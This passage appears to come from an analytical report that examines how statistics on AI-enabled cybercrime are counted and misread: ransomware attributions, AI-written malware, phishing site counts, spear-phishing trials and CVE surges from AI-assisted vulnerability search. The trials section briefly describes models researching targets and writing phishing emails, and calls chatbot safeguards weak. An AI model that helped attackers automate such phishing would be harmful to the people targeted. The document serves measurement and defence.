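*Rethinking the Cybersecurity Arms Race*, a working paper from the MIT Sloan School of Management (Siegel, Zeijlemaker and colleagues, 2025), took counting by group much further. It attributed 2,272 of 2,811 ransomware attacks in 2023 and 2024, or 80.83%, to groups that used AI. Its subtitle described 80% of ransomware attacks as "AI-Driven".

The 2,272 is exactly the sum of all the attacks listed for eight groups, from LockBit with 815 to FunkSec with 74. The researchers therefore counted every listed attack by a group they had labelled as a user of AI, and didn't need to find AI in any particular attack.

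The evidence for the labels was also thin. For four of the groups, which carried out 1,707 of the attacks, the list cites US government advisories. Kevin Beaumont, a security researcher who monitors many ransomware groups, objected that these never mention AI. For Akira, with 314 attacks, the list cites a web page that warned of AI-driven attacks in 2025, after the period in question. FunkSec is the only group whose source has a title linking AI to attacks the group had already made. Counting only FunkSec would lower the share to 2.6%. The paper also gives WannaCry and NotPetya, two 2017 outbreaks, as examples of AI-powered attacks.

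Two of the paper's four authors worked for Safe Security, a cybersecurity company. The claim circulated for months. In September 2025, Sivesind wrote in *When Ransomware Meets AI* that AI had "powered" more than 2,272 attacks. TechRadar's *Well, that is awkward* reports that Beaumont and another researcher, Marcus Hutchins, ridiculed the paper. MIT then removed the paper from its website and announced a revised version, according to Techzine's *Report on AI driven ransomware gave misleading picture*.

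*MIT Sloan Quietly Shelves A.I. Ransomware Study* also quotes Beaumont's argument that investigators keep tracing break-ins to familiar causes such as stolen passwords and unpatched devices. This counts against the idea that AI had transformed ransomware by 2025, but it doesn't show that attackers weren't using AI. A model can help someone exploit an unpatched device or sort through stolen passwords, and the investigator would still record the familiar cause.

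### Signs of AI in the code

Analysts can instead look for AI in each piece of malware. This is easiest when the program calls a model, because they can find the prompts in the program, as they did with LAMEHUG. When a model only helped write the code, the evidence is usually indirect.

In *What AI-generated malware looks like under the microscope*, Zorz (2026) interviewed Lindsay Kaye, who leads threat intelligence at the company HUMAN Security. To identify AI-written code, Kaye looks for neat comments that describe each function, uniform and well-spelled log messages, and emojis. Human programmers can produce all of these too. Compiling a program into the form a computer runs removes the comments, and obfuscation tools, which scramble code to make it harder to analyse, hide more of the evidence. In that job, Kaye had not knowingly taken apart any malware written entirely by AI.

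Sometimes malware contains more distinctive evidence of the model used to write it. CrowdStrike found that two ransomware programs, FunkLocker and RALord, shared encryption flaws specific to templates from WormGPT, a model without the usual safeguards. In other cases, researchers can only suggest that AI was involved. ThaiCERT's *Arkanix Stealer Malware Found Leveraging LLMs to Develop Code and Upgrade Features* (2026) presents LLM use as fact in its title, but its text, citing Kaspersky's research, says only that the malware "may have been" developed with help from LLMs.

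Kaspersky's August 2026 statements also rely on individual cases. Gadget's *AI advances malware threat* (2026) says at the top that language models "are generating" substantial portions of malicious software, but the body of the article says only that they are capable of it. Its examples are FunkSec and a 2025 campaign called RevengeHotels, in which attackers used models to write parts of the code that infected machines and downloaded further malware. These two cases show that criminals use models to write malware, but they don't show how often.

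All these methods catch careless attackers more easily than careful ones. A skilled programmer can have a model write a function, then remove the comments, fix the mistakes and obfuscate the result. The AI-written malware researchers have found is therefore probably cruder than what they have missed, which is another reason to be cautious about Unit 42's 405 samples.

Even if analysts could identify every piece of malware that AI had helped to write, the count would not measure uplift. Suppose they found that AI had helped with 80% of a year's malware. If the same people would otherwise have written the same programs by hand and attacked the same victims, AI would have saved them some work without increasing the harm. But if AI had helped with only 5%, and those programs had let attackers into companies they could not otherwise have breached, the uplift could be large.

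## Phishing counts and phishing success

The best-known count of phishing sites comes from the Anti-Phishing Working Group (APWG), an industry association whose members include banks, internet providers and police forces. APWG's *Phishing Activity Trends Report, 2nd Quarter 2026* (2026) reports 1,069,681 "attacks", 10% more than in the previous quarter. APWG counts each reported phishing site as an attack, regardless of how many people it fooled, if any.

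### How APWG counts a site

Members and the public forward phishing emails to APWG, and members also submit web addresses directly. One site can have thousands of addresses. A phisher with a fake bank page at secure-bank.example can send one person to secure-bank.example/a7f3 and the next to secure-bank.example/k92d, with the same page at both. Using a different address for each person gets around blocklists of exact addresses and lets the phisher see who clicked. APWG therefore reduces each address to its base and counts the distinct bases. This removes much of the inflation that affects malware counts, though a phisher who registers a hundred cheap domains for one fake page can still add a hundred sites to the count.

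Phishing can appear to rise or fall depending on what is counted. Japan's Council of Anti-Phishing received 82,338 reports in August 2026, 24.5% more than in July, according to Security NEXT's *フィッシング攻撃の報告数が増加* (2026). But the number of distinct addresses fell by 8% to 39,800. About 52% of the reports involved a hostname (the part of an address that names the server) that phishers had used ten or more times.

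APWG also counts email "campaigns", meaning distinct subject lines. A language model can write a new subject for every message, so a thousand emails leading to one site could count as a thousand campaigns. Blocked reports lower the count. APWG's *Phishing Activity Trends Report, 4th Quarter 2025* (2026) records a fall from 81,710 campaigns to 45,355 in one quarter and notes that mail systems were stopping users from forwarding phishing emails flagged as harmful. The text of APWG's *Phishing Activity Trends Report, 1st Quarter 2026* (2026) gives 35,583 campaigns for the next quarter, but the monthly figures beside it add up to 50,745, so campaigns either fell by 22% or rose by 12%. The report also omits APWG's usual remark that the number can be a rough proxy for the amount of phishing.

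### Did phishing rise after ChatGPT?

The table gives the number of phishing sites in each quarter. The figures come from the reports already mentioned and from APWG's reports for Q4 2022, Q4 2023, Q1 2024 and Q1 2025. The values for the first half of 2022 are an average calculated from the annual total.

| Year | Q1 | Q2 | Q3 | Q4 |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 2022 | about 1,050,000 | about 1,050,000 | 1,270,883 | 1,350,037 |
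| 2023 | 1,624,144 | 1,286,208 | 999,956 | 1,077,501 |
| 2024 | 963,994 | 877,536 | 932,923 | 989,123 |
| 2025 | 1,003,924 | 1,050,031 | 892,494 | 853,244 |
| 2026 | 971,181 | 1,069,681 | | |

APWG's phishing count rose by 20% in the first full quarter after ChatGPT's release in late 2022, fell by 38% over the next two quarters, and has stayed below its 2022 peak since. The latest figure is 16% below that for the third quarter of 2022, the last full quarter before the release. The steep growth came earlier. APWG's *Phishing Activity Trends Report, 3rd Quarter 2022* notes that the count had more than quintupled since the start of 2020, and attributes part of that quarter's record to persistent phishers who went after a few particular targets.

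A change in the supply of domains helps explain the fall in 2023. The company Freenom stopped giving away domain names under five country endings, such as .TK, in January 2023, and phishers had used up their stocks by the middle of the year. In earlier years those domains had served 14% of phishing attacks worldwide, according to APWG. If that share still held and no phisher found a replacement, the loss would account for about 227,000 of the 624,000 sites that disappeared between the first and third quarters, or a little over a third.

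Without a baseline, the fall doesn't show that chatbots had no effect. The count has risen by 25% since the end of 2025, and June 2026 had the highest monthly count since April 2023. AI may have contributed to that rise. But Crane Authentication, one of APWG's founding members, saw a slight decrease in phishing addresses in the first quarter of 2026, when APWG's total rose by 14%.

Errors in the published series are large enough to reverse its trend. APWG's *Phishing Activity Trends Report, 2nd Quarter 2025* (2025) announced 1,130,393 attacks, but its monthly site counts add up to 1,050,031, the figure in the table. The difference of 80,362 is exactly the quarter's total of email campaigns, so someone apparently added the two together. Phishing fell by 5% in the year to mid-2026 if the published figure is used, but rose by 2% if the monthly counts are used.

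Another error happens to affect the quarter in which ChatGPT was released. APWG's *Phishing Activity Trends Report, 2nd Quarter 2023* gives the total for the fourth quarter of 2022 as 888,585, instead of the 1,350,037 published at the time. The lower number is probably the total for the fourth quarter of 2021. Anyone who used it as the baseline would calculate an 83% rise in phishing in the first full quarter after the release.

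### A second count moves the other way

The Cybercrime Information Center combines phishing reports from several sources and reduces them to unique attacks. Its *Phishing Landscape 2023* (2023) started with six million reports from May 2022 to April 2023, supplied by APWG and three other providers, and ended with about 1.8 million attacks. APWG's own count was much higher, at 4.8 million for just the last ten of those twelve months, even though the Center had more data.

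By 2026 the gap between the two counts had narrowed to about 5%. Cybercrime Information Center's *Phishing Activity* gives 1,028,332 attacks for February to April 2026, and APWG's monthly figures for the same period total 976,851.

| Average per month | 2022–23 | February–April 2026 | Change |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| APWG | 484,000 | 326,000 | −33% |
| Cybercrime Information Center | 150,000 | 343,000 | +129% |

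APWG's count fell by a third while the Center's more than doubled. The Center may have added feeds or changed its method in the meantime, so its figures don't prove that phishing doubled. APWG's figures don't prove that phishing fell, either. The early gap between the counts suggests that APWG's total for 2022 and 2023 included many addresses that the Center would have merged. If phishers later changed how they created addresses, APWG's count could have fallen without any fall in phishing. Someone could therefore cite a reputable series to argue either that phishing exploded after ChatGPT or that it shrank.

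KnowBe4's *Microsoft Observed 7.6 Billion Phishing Emails in Q2 2026* (2026) reports that Microsoft detected about 7.6 billion phishing emails in the second quarter of 2026, and that the monthly number fell by 11% from April to June. APWG's count of phishing sites rose by 31% over the same months. Some phishing involves no site. In business email compromise, a criminal poses as a colleague or supplier and usually asks for a reply or a payment. Microsoft's *Email threat landscape Q2 2026 trends and insights* (2026) describes an automated campaign of this kind that reached more than 67,000 users in under three hours. Even a campaign of this size may add nothing to the number of sites.

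### One gang, half the reports

Tyler Moore and Richard Clayton, then at the University of Cambridge, encountered these problems long before chatbots. *Examining the Impact of Website Take-down on Phishing* (2007) measured how long phishing sites reported to PhishTank, a public clearing house, stayed online. One group, known as the rock-phish gang, was responsible for around half of all the phishing activity they saw.

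The gang registered a domain and set it up so that any text placed in front of the domain name led to the same server, which held fake pages for many banks. Each email's address contained a different random string, so every reported email added a new address to a plain count, and the count grew with the gang's mailing list. Moore and Clayton had to group the addresses by domain before they could measure anything, much as analysts group malware samples by family.

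In *The Consequence of Non-Cooperation in the Fight Against Phishing* (2008), Moore and Clayton compared six months of feeds from several sources, including two companies that banks paid to get phishing sites removed. Each company missed, or was late to learn of, many sites that imitated its own clients and that others already knew about. The companies treated their lists as trade secrets. If they had started sharing them, each company's count would have jumped even if no new sites had appeared.

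A single gang can cause much of the rise in an industry figure. Fortra, a security company that contributes to APWG's reports, saw attempts at business email compromise by wire transfer rise by 136% in the last quarter of 2025, fall by 25% in the next quarter and rise by 88% in the one after. The number of attempts more than tripled in those nine months. Fortra attributed the first rise, and much of the second, to a group called Scripted Sparrow, which sends companies fake invoices for executive coaching.

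### The 1,265% rise

In October 2023 SlashNext, which sold protection against phishing, reported in *The State of Phishing 2023* that malicious phishing emails had increased by 1,265% since the fourth quarter of 2022. It linked the rise to ChatGPT, and articles about AI and crime still cite the figure.

SlashNext's reported increase of 1,265% means 13.65 times as many phishing emails. The baseline is the quarter in which ChatGPT appeared, and that timing is the main evidence linking the increase to ChatGPT. SlashNext counted only the emails its own systems caught, so new customers or a better detector would also raise the number. If APWG's count of phishing sites had grown at the same rate, it would have reached 18.4 million in the third quarter of 2023, but it fell by 26% to just under a million. Both changes could be real only if the average site had about 18 times as many emails pointing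 to it as before. SlashNext's figure more likely reflects changes at the company, such as in its customers or detection.

Phishing emails counted by Vade, another email security company, rose by 260% in December 2022, ChatGPT's first full month, according to BetaNews' *Phishing up 36 percent in the last quarter of 2022* (2023). Vade attributed the rise to the holidays and had seen a similar pattern at the end of 2021. The holidays can't explain SlashNext's number, since a busy final quarter would have raised the baseline it was measured against. But someone with only two months of Vade's data could easily have credited ChatGPT with more than tripling phishing.

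PhishFort's *Digital Threat Intelligence Report*, citing the training company Hoxhunt, states that the share of phishing emails with signs of AI assistance rose fourteenfold in one month over the holidays, after staying under 5% for most of 2025. From a base of 4%, that would take the share to 56%. Millions of criminals are unlikely to have changed their habits in the same month, so a better explanation seems to be a few large campaigns, or one popular phishing kit that began using a model. Like the share of malware written with AI, this figure doesn't measure uplift.

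### Trials that measure clicks

To find out whether AI makes phishing more successful, researchers can send people test emails and record who clicks. Fred Heiding, Simon Lermen and colleagues did this in 2024 with 101 volunteers, and described the results in *Evaluating Large Language Models' Capability to Launch Fully Automated Spear Phishing Campaigns*. Spear phishing means phishing tailored to its target. Their tool, built on GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, searched the web for a person, assembled a profile and wrote an email to match. They divided the volunteers into four groups:

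| Email received | Share who clicked |
|---|---:|
| Generic phishing email | 12% |
| Written by human experts | 54% |
| Researched and written by AI | 54% |
| Written by AI with a human correcting it | 56% |

The efficacy uplift in this trial depends on what the attacker would have done without AI. It is a factor of 4.5 for a criminal who would have sent the generic email, but 1 for an expert who would have written a tailored one by hand, because AI only saves the expert time. Heiding and colleagues estimated that automation could make phishing up to 50 times more profitable for an attacker with a large audience. This estimate comes from a model that depends on assumptions about what a click is worth.

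Each group had only about 25 people, so a click rate of 54% has a margin of error of roughly 20 percentage points. The gap between generic and tailored emails is too wide to be chance, but AI could have been considerably better or worse than the experts without the trial detecting it.

Larger studies from 2025 give a more precise comparison. In *Lateral Phishing With Large Language Models*, Mazal Bethany and colleagues tested emails that appeared to come from inside the organisation on the roughly 9,000 employees of a large university. The AI's emails worked as well as those written by communications professionals. Hoxhunt compared AI agents with its own human specialists in simulated attacks on its customers' staff. The agents were 31% less effective than the humans in 2023, 10% less effective in November 2024 and 24% more effective in March 2025. Hoxhunt sells phishing training, so it has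 a reason to publicise such a result, but it repeated the same comparison over time, which makes the trend better evidence of change than any single trial.

These percentages are relative. If the specialists got 5% of recipients to click, an agent 24% more effective would get 6.2%. The 4.5-fold gap in the 2024 trial is much larger, mainly because it is between AI and generic spam, whereas Hoxhunt compared AI with skilled people.

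In another 2025 study, Heiding and Lermen got several chatbots to write phishing emails and sent a selection to 108 senior volunteers in California. About 11% of them clicked. The study showed that the chatbots' safeguards were weak and that the emails could work. But no group received emails written by people, so we can't tell from it how much AI added.

The topic of a phishing email can matter more than who wrote it. In a 2025 study of whether training helps, Grant Ho and colleagues sent ten simulated phishing campaigns to more than 19,500 employees of a healthcare organisation over eight months. Fewer than 2% of recipients fell for the least effective lure, a request to update an email password, while about 31% fell for a supposed change to the vacation policy. An AI that happened to choose the vacation lure would fool more people than a human who chose the password request, even if it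 wrote no better. Trials with one or two emails per group can't separate the effect of the topic from the effect of the writer.

All these AI trials used models much weaker than those available at the end of 2026. Current models could probably research a target more thoroughly and keep up a conversation after the target replies, which a trial of single emails doesn't test. APWG reports that Fortra has seen more two-step phishing, in which the criminal first sends a plausible business inquiry and sends the link only after the victim answers.

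### Clicks are not thefts

A phishing trial that ends when the recipient clicks a link leaves out most of what an attack needs to succeed. The email first has to reach the inbox, which spam filters often prevent. Clicking the link only opens a page, and the phisher still needs the recipient to type in a password. The phisher then has to get past any second login step and find something worth stealing.

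In an invented example, a gang sends a million generic emails a month. It then starts using AI to tailor them, sends half as many and gets four times the click rate:

| | Emails | Click rate | Clicks | Clickers who give a usable password | Passwords stolen |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Before AI | 1,000,000 | 0.5% | 5,000 | 10% | 500 |
| With AI | 500,000 | 2% | 10,000 | 10% | 1,000 |
| With AI, warier clickers | 500,000 | 2% | 10,000 | 4% | 400 |

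In the second row, the number of emails halves while clicks and stolen passwords double. An analyst counting emails would report that the threat had shrunk. An analyst counting sites might see no change, since every email could lead to the same page. In the last row, the better emails draw in more careful people, most of whom notice something wrong at the login page. Clicks double again, but the gang gets fewer passwords than before. Click rate tracks harm more closely than a count of emails does, but it can still move in the opposite direction from harm.

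Incident responders study break-ins that succeeded. *IR trends Q3 2026* (Johnson, 2026) reports that phishing was again the most common way in among the cases handled by Cisco Talos, Cisco's security research and response arm. This shows that phishing still works, but a ranking can't show whether it is succeeding more often, because phishing would also stay on top if every method declined together. The ranking also leaves out victims who never called Cisco.

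### When cheap volume is the uplift

However, an attacker doesn't need a better click rate if each message costs almost nothing. Suppose a tailored email takes $5 of someone's time to write, and one in a thousand brings in $1,000. Each email then brings in $1 on average, for a net loss of $4, so attackers send it only to unusually rich targets. If AI cuts the cost to five cents, the same email makes an average profit of 95 cents, and the attacker can send it to everyone. The harm from this volume uplift is as real as the harm from more persuasive emails.

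The reply is right about tailored emails, but it applies much less to generic spam, which was already almost free to produce before language models, as new malware files were. A count that combines the two will therefore barely change when tailored emails increase, which is the change that matters. Fortra estimates that Scripted Sparrow sends up to 6 million targeted emails a month, while Microsoft detects about 2.5 billion phishing emails a month. If the gang doubled its output and Microsoft caught every additional message, the total would rise by about a quarter of one percent. The ordinary drift between April and June 2026 was 11%.

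## Vulnerability reports after AI joined the search

Published software vulnerabilities have multiplied since attackers took up AI, while malware files and phishing sites have not. A vulnerability is a flaw that lets someone make a program do what its owner never intended, such as hand over files without a password. The public catalogue of these flaws is called CVE (Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures), and each entry is also called a CVE. The tracker CVE.ICU counted 48,150 new entries in 2025 and 97,664 in 2026 by the morning of 14 November, according to Cornelißen's *100.000 CVEs* (2026). But defenders file most of the reports behind these entries, so the total mostly reflects how hard defenders are looking.

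### How a flaw becomes an entry

Typically, a researcher finds a flaw and tells the program's developers privately. The developers check the report and, if they agree with it, write a fix. An organisation authorised to assign CVE numbers gives the flaw one and publishes a short record, usually when the fix comes out. The US National Vulnerability Database then adds details such as a severity score.

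NIST, which runs that database, describes MITRE, the non-profit that maintains the catalogue, as the main source of numbers. Other authorised organisations, called numbering authorities, now do most of the work. There were more than 500 of them by May 2026, according to the CVE Program's *CVE Announce* (2026), and each has its own priorities. Gamblin (2026), in *CVE 2026 Half-Year Forecast Update*, shows how much a few of them can move the total:

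| Numbering authority | January–April 2025 | January–April 2026 |
|---|---:|---:|
| GitHub | 785 | 4,313 |
| VulDB | 1,419 | 2,210 |
| Patchstack | 3,219 | 1,828 |
| MITRE | 1,823 | 1,293 |
| VulnCheck | 26 | 837 |
| Mozilla | 73 | 176 |

GitHub, which hosts much of the world's open-source code, accounted for more than half of the year's growth up to April. It was working through a large backlog of older security advisories that had no CVE numbers. The flaws were already public, so attackers learned little from the new entries. The total can also fall for administrative reasons. Gooding's *November CVEs Fell 25% YoY, Driven by Slowdowns at Major CNAs* traces a drop in November 2025 to slowdowns at a few authorities, including Patchstack, which was busy with an internal migration.

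The number of entries also depends on how an authority divides flaws into entries. A mistake that appears in ten places in a program might get one entry or ten. Gamblin reports that Anthropic's models found 22 vulnerabilities that Mozilla fixed in version 148 of its Firefox browser, and 271 older bugs fixed in version 150. Mozilla published only 176 CVEs from January to April, so many of those 293 flaws must have shared an entry or received none.

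### The forecasts and the surge

Gamblin counted 14,287 entries added to the catalogue in 2020. Trend Micro (2026) puts the total at roughly 40,000 for 2024 and 48,185 for 2025. FIRST, an international association of incident response teams, counted 49,972 for 2025, according to Computer Weekly. Counts for 2026 also differ. The security company VulnCheck gave a total of 93,450 in an article on 9 November and 100,222 four days later. Even at that summer's record pace, four days would have added only about 1,400 entries, so the lower figure was probably out of date or incomplete.

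In February 2026, FIRST forecast a median of 59,427 CVE entries for the year, with a 90% interval from 30,012 to 117,673 (SecureWorld, *FIRST Forecast*, 2026). *FIRST raises 2026 vulnerability forecast to 66,000 CVEs* (Salivio, 2026) reports that the association raised its forecast in June because entries were running 46.3% above the projected level. Gamblin, who worked on the forecast, got that figure by comparing the 20,293 entries from January to April with monthly projections that add up to only 43,757 for the whole year, well below the published median. Scaled up to match that median, the projections give about 18,800 entries by the end of April, and the actual count was 8% higher.

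Disclosures surged only later. Greig (2026) reports in *Google* that Google's threat researchers counted 5,045 disclosures in January and 10,740 in August. In September the US cybersecurity agency, CISA, cited a projection of 96,000 entries by the end of the year, and CVE.ICU's count passed that figure by mid-November. The total was still within FIRST's original interval, but the top of that interval was nearly four times the bottom.

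If the total had grown by 20% in 2026, as it did in 2025, the year would have ended with about 58,000 entries. By mid-November the total was already about 40,000 higher than that. Josh Bressers of VulnCheck attributes "a majority of what we're seeing" to AI-assisted searching. In May, Gamblin found that AI accounted for less than 1% of entries, but he could count only flaws whose finders credited AI, and most of the surge came later. AI may also have created some of the flaws, since people now use it to write a lot of software.

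A narrower count suggests that the surge was more than a backlog of old reports being cleared. *Disclosed CVEs* (Emberson, 2026) counted only flaws rated high or critical and disclosed by notable organisations. There were about 1,300 in June 2026, some 3.5 times the monthly record before Anthropic announced its Mythos model in April. So AI very probably made it much easier to find serious flaws. Attackers could use that capability too, but the people whose discoveries appear in these counts were mostly trying to get the flaws fixed.

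### A fix for some users, a guide for attackers

Once a flaw is public, attackers can compare the old and new versions of the program to see what the developers changed and work out how to attack anyone who hasn't updated. Google's researchers think attackers may increasingly use language models for this comparison. Their example is a flaw in BeyondTrust software that an AI research agent had found by itself. Google saw one group exploiting it within four days of disclosure, and five more within seven days.

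*Drupal Flaw Found by Anthropic Scanner Exploited in Attacks* (Kovacs, 2026) describes a similar case involving a flaw in Drupal, a system for running websites. After attackers began exploiting the flaw, CISA gave federal agencies three days to patch it. In both cases, an AI tool used by defenders found the flaw first, and attackers then exploited it against people who had not installed the fix.

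Each of these flaws adds one entry to the total, and so does a flaw that every user patches before anyone attacks. But a flaw that an attacker finds with AI and keeps secret adds nothing. Google's *Read our new report on AI-powered threats and our latest defenses* describes the first attack code that the company believes someone developed with AI for a flaw defenders didn't yet know about. The attacker had planned to use it widely, and Google thinks that finding the code may have prevented this. The CVE total doesn't reflect this kind of offensive uplift until a defender makes such a discovery.

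More reports could even mean less harm in the long run. deSouza (2026), in *Defending Your Enterprise When AI Models Can Find Vulnerabilities Faster Than Ever*, expects AI to make code harder to exploit than ever once developers build it into their work, but warns of a dangerous period before then. A rising number of reports is consistent with both the dangerous period and the later improvement.

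### Anthropic's search with Claude Mythos

Anthropic started Project Glasswing on 7 April 2026. It gave selected companies and open-source organisations access to its Mythos model to look for flaws in important software, and it also searched open-source projects itself. The project has produced counts that differ by several orders of magnitude:

| What was counted | Number |
|---|---:|
| Flaws verified across the project, by October | at least 129,000 |
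| Candidate flaws in open-source software | 37,966 |
| Candidates reviewed by outside experts | 6,376 |
| Candidates the reviewers confirmed | 6,009 |
| Flaws reported to maintainers | 5,087 |
| Flaws for which maintainers released a fix | 629 |
| CVEs credited to Anthropic | 442 |
| Credited CVEs that attackers were known to have used | 2 |

The first figure comes from The Hacker News' *Anthropic Expands Claude Access for Vetted Cyber Teams* (2026) and presumably includes flaws that partners found in their own products. Partners can fix those quietly, without a CVE. Cornelißen's *Glasswing* (2026) and EconoTimes' *Anthropic Dashboard Lists 37,966 Vulnerability Candidates, 6,009 Confirmed Valid* (2026) collect the next five figures, which describe Anthropic's open-source work as of 2 November. The last two come from VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming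 Findings* (2026), which appeared two weeks before the news of the Drupal attacks.

Cornelißen points out that maintainers had released fixes for 629 flaws, which is 12% of the 5,087 reported to them. That rate is low, but it reflects the maintainers' capacity as much as the model. VulnCheck, which sells vulnerability data and so has a commercial interest in the subject, called the number of fixes a "staggering failure". It compared the 217 flaws marked as fixed in Anthropic's public ledger with all 37,966 candidates, which gives a rate of 0.6%, but maintainers can't be expected to fix flaws that nobody has reported to them.

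Anthropic's headline figure needs similar care. Reviewers confirmed 94.2% of the candidates they examined, but they examined only 17% of the total. Duplicates and flaws that maintainers decline to fix count as confirmed. Mythos is also much better at finding flaws than at judging their severity. In an earlier round of 1,752 candidates that it had rated high or critical, reviewers confirmed 90.6% as real but only 62.4% as high or critical, according to Anthropic.

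Anthropic has a good reason to keep unfixed flaws secret, but the secrecy means nobody else can verify the larger numbers. In June, Schneier complained in *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update* (2026) that Anthropic was asking people to trust it without releasing details. By November, about four fifths of the candidates had still not appeared in the ledger.

### What happened at curl

curl is a widely used open-source tool for transferring data over the internet. Its lead maintainer, Daniel Stenberg, had long offered a bounty, a cash reward for anyone who reported a real vulnerability. Chatbots made it easy to try for the money. Someone with no knowledge of the code could ask a model for a security report and submit a confident description of a critical flaw that didn't exist. The maintainers then had to work out why it was wrong, which took far longer than generating it.

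Stenberg made reporters declare on a form whether they had used AI, but after three or four reports people stopped admitting it. He banned offenders, but they could open new accounts. Public shaming helped a little. IT Pro's *A torrent of AI slop submissions forced an open source project* reports that early in 2026 the project received seven submissions in sixteen hours, bringing the total for the year to 20. The project stopped paying bounties at the end of January.

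Even then, Stenberg saw value in some AI-assisted reports. Tsai's *curl Removes Bug Bounties* quotes an account that Stenberg knew of more than a hundred good ones that had led to corrections. A skilled person who uses AI to find suspicious code and then tests it is doing something quite different from someone who pastes in a chatbot's answer.

The later reports from Anthropic's models fall in between. In May, Stenberg described a Mythos scan that had produced five supposedly confirmed vulnerabilities. After hours of checking, the curl team was left with one, of low severity. Later in the year, Anthropic's scanner for open-source projects produced another series. VulnCheck says that of 34 published reports, curl rejected 19 as not being vulnerabilities, accepted six as low severity and had yet to assess nine. Curl therefore accepted 24% of the 25 it had assessed, far below Anthropic's figure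 of 94.2%. Part of the gap may arise because a reviewer can confirm a real bug that the maintainers don't consider a security problem. The scanner also sends projects unreviewed reports if they ask for them.

On 26 October 2026, curl stopped accepting private reports of low- and medium-severity vulnerabilities, which people now have to file as public issues. Cornelißen reports that the project gave the "avalanche" of submissions as its reason.

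One project can't show how useful AI is for finding flaws in general. Many people had already searched curl's code closely, while the same developer's models found hundreds of bugs in Firefox. But curl does show that a project can be overwhelmed by invalid reports while adding almost nothing to the CVE total, because those reports take up maintainers' time but never receive a CVE number.

### Flaws that attackers are known to use

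CISA keeps a separate list of vulnerabilities that attackers have used, the Known Exploited Vulnerabilities catalogue. It added 187 flaws in 2023, 185 in 2024 and 245 in 2025, bringing the catalogue's total to 1,484, according to heise online's *CISA catalog of attacked vulnerabilities grew by 20 percent in 2025*. Gamblin found 1,587 on the list by 1 May 2026, or 103 more in four months.

| Measure | 2025 | 2026 |
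|---|---:|---:|
| All new CVEs | 48,150 | 20,293 by the end of April |
| Additions to CISA's catalogue | 245 | 103 by 1 May |
| Additions as a share of new CVEs | 0.5% | 0.5% |
| New flaws that Google knew attackers had used | 127 | 141 by the end of August |

In early 2026, CISA's additions to its list of exploited flaws and the CVE total were both about a quarter above their 2025 monthly averages. The share of CVEs that CISA added fell once the total rose sharply. In August CISA added 30 flaws, according to SOCRadar's *CVE trends* (2026), or about 0.3% of the 10,740 disclosures Google counted. VulnCheck uses a broader list of exploited flaws and puts the share at a steady 1.4%. If the total has doubled, a steady share means the number of exploited flaws has also doubled, from roughly 670 a year to more than 1,300.

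Google's count also points to a real increase. At the pace of the first eight months, it would reach about 212 by the end of the year, 67% more than in 2025. Google attributes the rise mainly to attackers quickly exploiting flaws that are already public. Faster exploitation is closer to offensive uplift than anything in the CVE total. Google's researchers say that AI is measurably changing the pace of exploitation, but their count doesn't show how much of the increase AI caused. Some of it could also have come from more groups attacking, or from investigators detecting more attacks.

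All of these lists miss attacks that nobody has noticed, and GCVE, a database that compares them, shows that some include flaws that others lack. Zero Day Clock, which combines several lists, added 674 entries in the first eight months of 2026, almost five times Google's number. Some of those were old flaws that a catalogue had only just listed, whereas Google counted flaws disclosed and exploited in the same period. A list also gives a flaw one entry whether attackers used it against a single office or ten thousand companies.

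Another problem with the exploited share is that its two counts cover different sets of flaws. CISA's additions for a given year include flaws published in earlier years, while the total of new CVEs grows whenever more organisations start assigning numbers. When GitHub assigned CVE numbers to thousands of old advisories, it lowered the exploited share without making anyone safer. Zero Day Clock does not divide one count by the other, largely for this reason.

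### How quickly attackers move

If AI helps attackers turn published flaws into working attacks, the time between disclosure and first use should shrink. AI OSINT (2026), an automated analysis, compared the flaws that CISA added to its catalogue between 1 January and 5 March in 2025 and in 2026. The median time from a CVE's publication to its listing fell from 36.5 days to 13 days.

This apparently dramatic change comes from small samples. CISA added 50 flaws in the first period and 47 in the second. The share listed within 30 days rose from 48% to 57.4%, or from 24 flaws to 27. A difference of three flaws is weak evidence that attackers changed how they work.

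The analysis also measures when CISA listed a flaw, not when attackers first used it, so CISA may just have become quicker. Growth in the number of CVEs can also shorten the median by itself. Suppose attackers use 25 flaws from each year's CVEs within a month and another 25 two years later. In a normal year, half of the additions to CISA's list are new flaws. If both the number of CVEs and the number that attackers use quickly double one year, the list gains 50 new flaws and 25 old ones. Two thirds of the additions are now recent and the median drops sharply, although attackers haven't become faster at exploiting a given flaw.

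Assigning CVE numbers late distorts the measure in the same direction. If GitHub assigns a CVE to a flaw that has been public for three years and attackers use it a week later, the delay appears to be a week. A better measure would be the time from when a fix or description first became public to the first observed attack. Cases such as the BeyondTrust flaw can be timed this way, but it is hard to do for every flaw because investigators often don't know when the first attack happened.

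### The work behind the total

The total's one good use is to measure work, because someone has to read each new entry, decide whether the organisation uses the affected software and, if so, install the fix. Gamblin argues that most of the growth isn't a burden. He forecast that GitHub and VulnCheck would publish 10,800 entries between May and December 2026, and that only 69 would need urgent attention, because they were on CISA's list or had an estimated chance of exploitation above 10%. But a company has to sort through the entries, or pay someone to do so, before it knows which 69 are urgent.

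A longer queue can also increase risk even when the number of dangerous flaws stays the same. Suppose 2% of all CVEs affect a company's software, which would have been 963 flaws in 2025 and 1,953 by mid-November 2026. Suppose also that attackers will use 13 of them in each period, and that the company can fix 1,500. In 2025 it fixes everything. In 2026, if it takes the flaws in random order, it fixes only 77% of them and leaves about three of the 13 open.

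Abdullahi (2026), in *2026 CVEs Pass 100,000*, recommends that teams prioritize flaws that attackers are already using, that affect exposed systems, or that would hurt the business most if attacked. This helps a great deal, but a list of exploited flaws can't protect the first victims, because flaws are listed only after attackers have used them. Teams also rely on the National Vulnerability Database for severity scores and product details, and its workload is growing too. Submissions to it rose by 263% between 2020 and 2025, and in the first quarter of 2026 they were a third higher than a year earlier.

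Maintainers and the people who find flaws also have queues. Anthropic calls human review "the rate limiting step" and says it has confirmed flaws that it hasn't yet had the capacity to report. Other people may find these in the meantime. The number of duplicates in Anthropic's ledger rose from two in September to 1,670 in November, according to VulnCheck. Some of that increase may just reflect Anthropic updating the ledger in large batches. But if other defenders are finding the same flaws, attackers with similar models can find them too, and they have more time to do so when a flaw stays in a queue for months.

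## Weighting by novelty: malware families and new techniques

Because altered copies inflate malware counts, analysts can give more weight to threats that are new in kind by counting malware families or attack techniques instead of files. Both approaches remove much of the inflation from polymorphism. But they depend on someone's judgement of what is new, and AI can increase harm without adding anything new.

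### How samples become families

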